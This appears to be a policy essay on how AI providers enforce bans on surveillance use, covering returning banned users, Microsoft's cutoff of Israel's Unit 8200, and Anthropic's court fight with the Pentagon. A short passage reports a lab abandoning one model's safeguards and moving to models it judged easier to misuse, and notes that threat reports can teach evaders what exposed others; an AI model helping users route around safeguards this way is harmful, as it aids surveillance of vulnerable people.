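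Most monitoring doesn't need a frontier model. A small model can sort posts by topic or flag a name, and the code in OpenAI's "Peer Review" case specified one that runs on a laptop. The users in Anthropic's ten surveillance cases worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a Fable model on Raschka's scale, so a security service can now download a model that is probably better than anything those users had.

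Building a surveillance system is harder than running one, so closed models' lead of a few months might matter more for building. The Malian consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers. Even so, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take less than eight hours. A programmer can break much of a large system into tasks of that size. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but a ministry can afford them.

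Defenders of bans say that bans make misuse harder. Banned users have to find new phone numbers, payment cards and proxies, and at least one reseller offering cheap access to Claude was stealing its customers' logins. A ban can also come before a project is finished. S2T's platform was at the pilot stage when Anthropic closed the company's account, though S2T may have finished the work with another model. The clearest evidence that restrictions hinder misuse comes from Zhipu, a Chinese lab that gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards got in its way. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, where it thought the safeguards were weaker.

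The threat reports may achieve more than the bans. Anthropic named Mali's intelligence service as the customer for the platform, called Lakana 360, and said that its builder had designed it to get around laws requiring court orders. Malian lawyers and journalists can use that information even while the system keeps running. Anthropic's findings on S2T also supported a 2023 investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories that had relied on a leaked company brochure. But careful users can also learn from the reports what gave others away, and anyone who moves to a local model won't appear in later reports.

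### Counting the users who return

Providers could settle part of this argument with figures on returning users. The most useful figures would show what share of banned users come back within 30 and 90 days, how they get in, and whether they resume the same project at the same pace. A single company's figures would leave out people who moved to a rival, but providers could find them by comparing coded versions of banned users' phone numbers and payment details, without exchanging any conversations.

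A low return rate would still be ambiguous, because a provider can't easily tell users who hide well from users who have given up. It could estimate how many it is missing from the overlap between two searches, as biologists do with two catches when they count fish. Suppose it finds 100 returning users through payment details and 80 through their work habits, with 20 on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the payment search is finding about a quarter of all returning users (20 of the 80), so there are about 400 in total, and 240 of them are on neither list. If both methods mainly catch careless people, the true total is higher than 400.

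That would still leave out everyone who had switched to a local model. To count them, researchers would need procurement records, leaked documents or the tools' code, any of which might name the model that replaced ChatGPT or Claude. The case for scanning would be much stronger if those sources showed projects stalling for months after a ban than if they showed a new model in place within a week.

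## When the user is a friendly government

Most of the surveillance users that OpenAI and Anthropic have banned seemed to work for China or Iran, where neither company sells its models, so the bans cost the companies very little. Since 2025, Microsoft and Anthropic have each had a dispute over surveillance with a government that was a valuable customer. These disputes are the best test of whether providers practise selective enforcement, which means applying a rule to some governments' users but not to others who do the same thing.

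### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Davies and Abraham (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then built a system that stored recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

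In May 2025, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Nine days after the Guardian's story, it opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he presented the decision as an ordinary commercial choice, since every company decides what to offer its customers. WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) reports that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including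 the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Microsoft reached this finding without opening the ministry's files. Smith said the reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, as quoted in Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, and staff emails may mention what it is for. So a provider can enforce a rule against surveillance without reading what its customer stores. But Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the company acted only after journalists with leaked documents told it where to look.

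Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft cut off its access. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The unit lost some AI services and had to move its data, but there is no public evidence that it recorded fewer calls.

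Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. Amnesty, Access Now and other groups pressed Microsoft to go further in a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the data had facilitated war crimes.

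Smith said that Microsoft had applied its principle against mass surveillance in every country, as Szkutak (2025) reported in *Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli military unit over Palestinian surveillance*. One case can't establish that, but it does show that a large American company will sometimes cut off an ally's intelligence service, at least under pressure from the press and its own staff.

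### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic's dispute began over police work. In September 2025 two senior Trump administration officials complained that the company had refused to let contractors for federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In some cases contractors had no good alternative, because Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

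The military's version of the usage policy was looser, permitting foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts.

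Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has warned that an agency could use the websites someone visits, the accounts they follow and their phone's location during prayers to infer that they belong to a particular mosque. The Pentagon already buys location and browsing data from commercial suppliers, and AI makes the data easy to combine.

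On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence systems on security grounds, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

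Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. His under secretary Emil Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat in a memo, but on the morning of 4 March he wrote to Amodei about a contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

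### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company went to two courts. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that openly insisting on contract terms did not pose such a risk. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

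Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

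The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and it sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this had raised doubts about whether the company would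 make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on motive, because both designations came from the same decision by Hegseth. The D.C. Circuit held that he excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court also gave the Pentagon more deference on security.

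Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. A refused contract term would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why his officials kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and sabotage. She described the choice facing whichever company replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The ruling therefore makes it expensive for a company to apply a surveillance rule to the US government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than any provider loses by closing a few accounts in China.

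On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

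### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI added within days that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial suppliers.

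The added wording is an improvement, because purchased data is where the law is weakest. But "intentionally" could still allow an agency to pick up information about Americans while watching someone else, and the clause is framed as consistent with existing law. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI had not yet revised the terms.

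Google's terms are less certain because Google has not published them. According to press reports in April 2026, it agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. If the reports are accurate, the surveillance clause is closer to a statement of intent than a ban.

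All three companies have addressed mass surveillance of Americans in some form. Anthropic lost its contracts because it wouldn't accept current law as the only limit on what the Pentagon could do with its models.

### Is the enforcement selective?

The rules are openly one-sided. Anthropic's contract protected only Americans, although a model can profile foreign critics just as easily. A Chinese official who used Claude to monitor large numbers of Germans would lose the account, while an American intelligence officer who did the same might be doing permitted foreign intelligence work. OpenAI's promise not to support mass surveillance also covers only domestic surveillance. Its threat reports have described their purpose as building "democratic AI", which includes stopping authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states, so the purpose is defined by the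 type of government as well as the type of conduct.

Detection is even more lopsided. Providers may be biased in whose accounts they search, and governments with contracts can escape the search altogether. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. The court in California described Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. There are sensible security reasons for keeping a supplier out of classified systems, but the effect is that Anthropic can catch a provincial Chinese official from his own messages, while an American agency breaking the same rule would probably come to light only through a leak, as Unit 8200 did.

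The published cases point the same way, though less firmly. OpenAI described seven surveillance requests between February 2025 and June 2026, including attempts to identify critics, and all seven were apparently linked to China. Anthropic's ten cases were more varied, with only four from China and one involving S2T, the apparently Israeli-Singaporean company. So companies can find such work outside China, including in countries friendly to the United States. But OpenAI's seven cases are a small sample, and it has exposed other misuse in friendly countries. In 2024 it named STOIC, an Israeli company, for running influence operations.

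China has not officially made this case in any detail. When CNN asked about OpenAI's October 2025 report, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposed groundless attacks and slander. He could have made a stronger complaint by asking how many requests from American agencies OpenAI had refused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many such requests they refuse.

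White House officials have made the opposite charge, telling Albergotti they worried that Anthropic enforced its rules according to politics and kept its terms vague enough to do so. They were right about the vagueness, since Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" for police work. The evidence of political bias is weak. Anthropic was already barring most police uses in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and the officials gave no example of a use it allowed another administration but refused this one. Amodei's public criticism of the government's plans for AI is not evidence that he applied the rule unevenly.

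The best argument for treating governments differently is that some commit worse abuses than others and some face more checks. China has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, and people there have no independent court to go to when the police misuse a database. In the United States, Anthropic sued the defence secretary, won in one court and is still fighting in another. Newspapers covered the dispute, and voters can remove the president's party. A provider that knows nothing else about two police forces has good reason to be more suspicious of the one that faces no independent checks.

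However, these checks mainly protect a government's own citizens. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israel's national elections, and the archive of their calls that the Guardian described was far larger than anything in OpenAI's reports. The checks can also fail at home. EFF argues that the US government has a long history of illegally watching its own citizens without adequate oversight by judges. The defence therefore justifies closer scrutiny of authoritarian governments, but not an exemption for what democracies do to foreigners.

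### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and said those decisions belong to the president and the American people. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when it sells the military an essential tool and keeps control over lawful uses of it. The D.C. Circuit's majority similarly worried about restricted models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

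This argument is serious for battlefield systems, where a refusal at the wrong moment could kill soldiers. It is much weaker for bulk analysis of Americans' data, which can usually wait while an agency finds another supplier. A company that declines a job others are willing to do has not vetoed it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

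Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic's right to refuse. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a joint brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. EFF and its allies argued in another brief that designing a model involves expressive choices, so forcing a company to remove its safeguards would be compelled speech. Lin ruled on retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected.

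But EFF wants Congress, not companies, to set the limits on government surveillance. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to military officials and an AI company deciding in closed contract negotiations how far the government can watch Americans. A company can change its mind, as Google did about its surveillance pledge, or lose the contract to a competitor with looser terms. A law would bind every agency, whichever model it used.

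That would also answer much of the Pentagon's complaint, because elected representatives would set the rules. For now, a contract for "all lawful uses" protects Americans only as much as existing law does, and existing law lets the Pentagon buy their location records.
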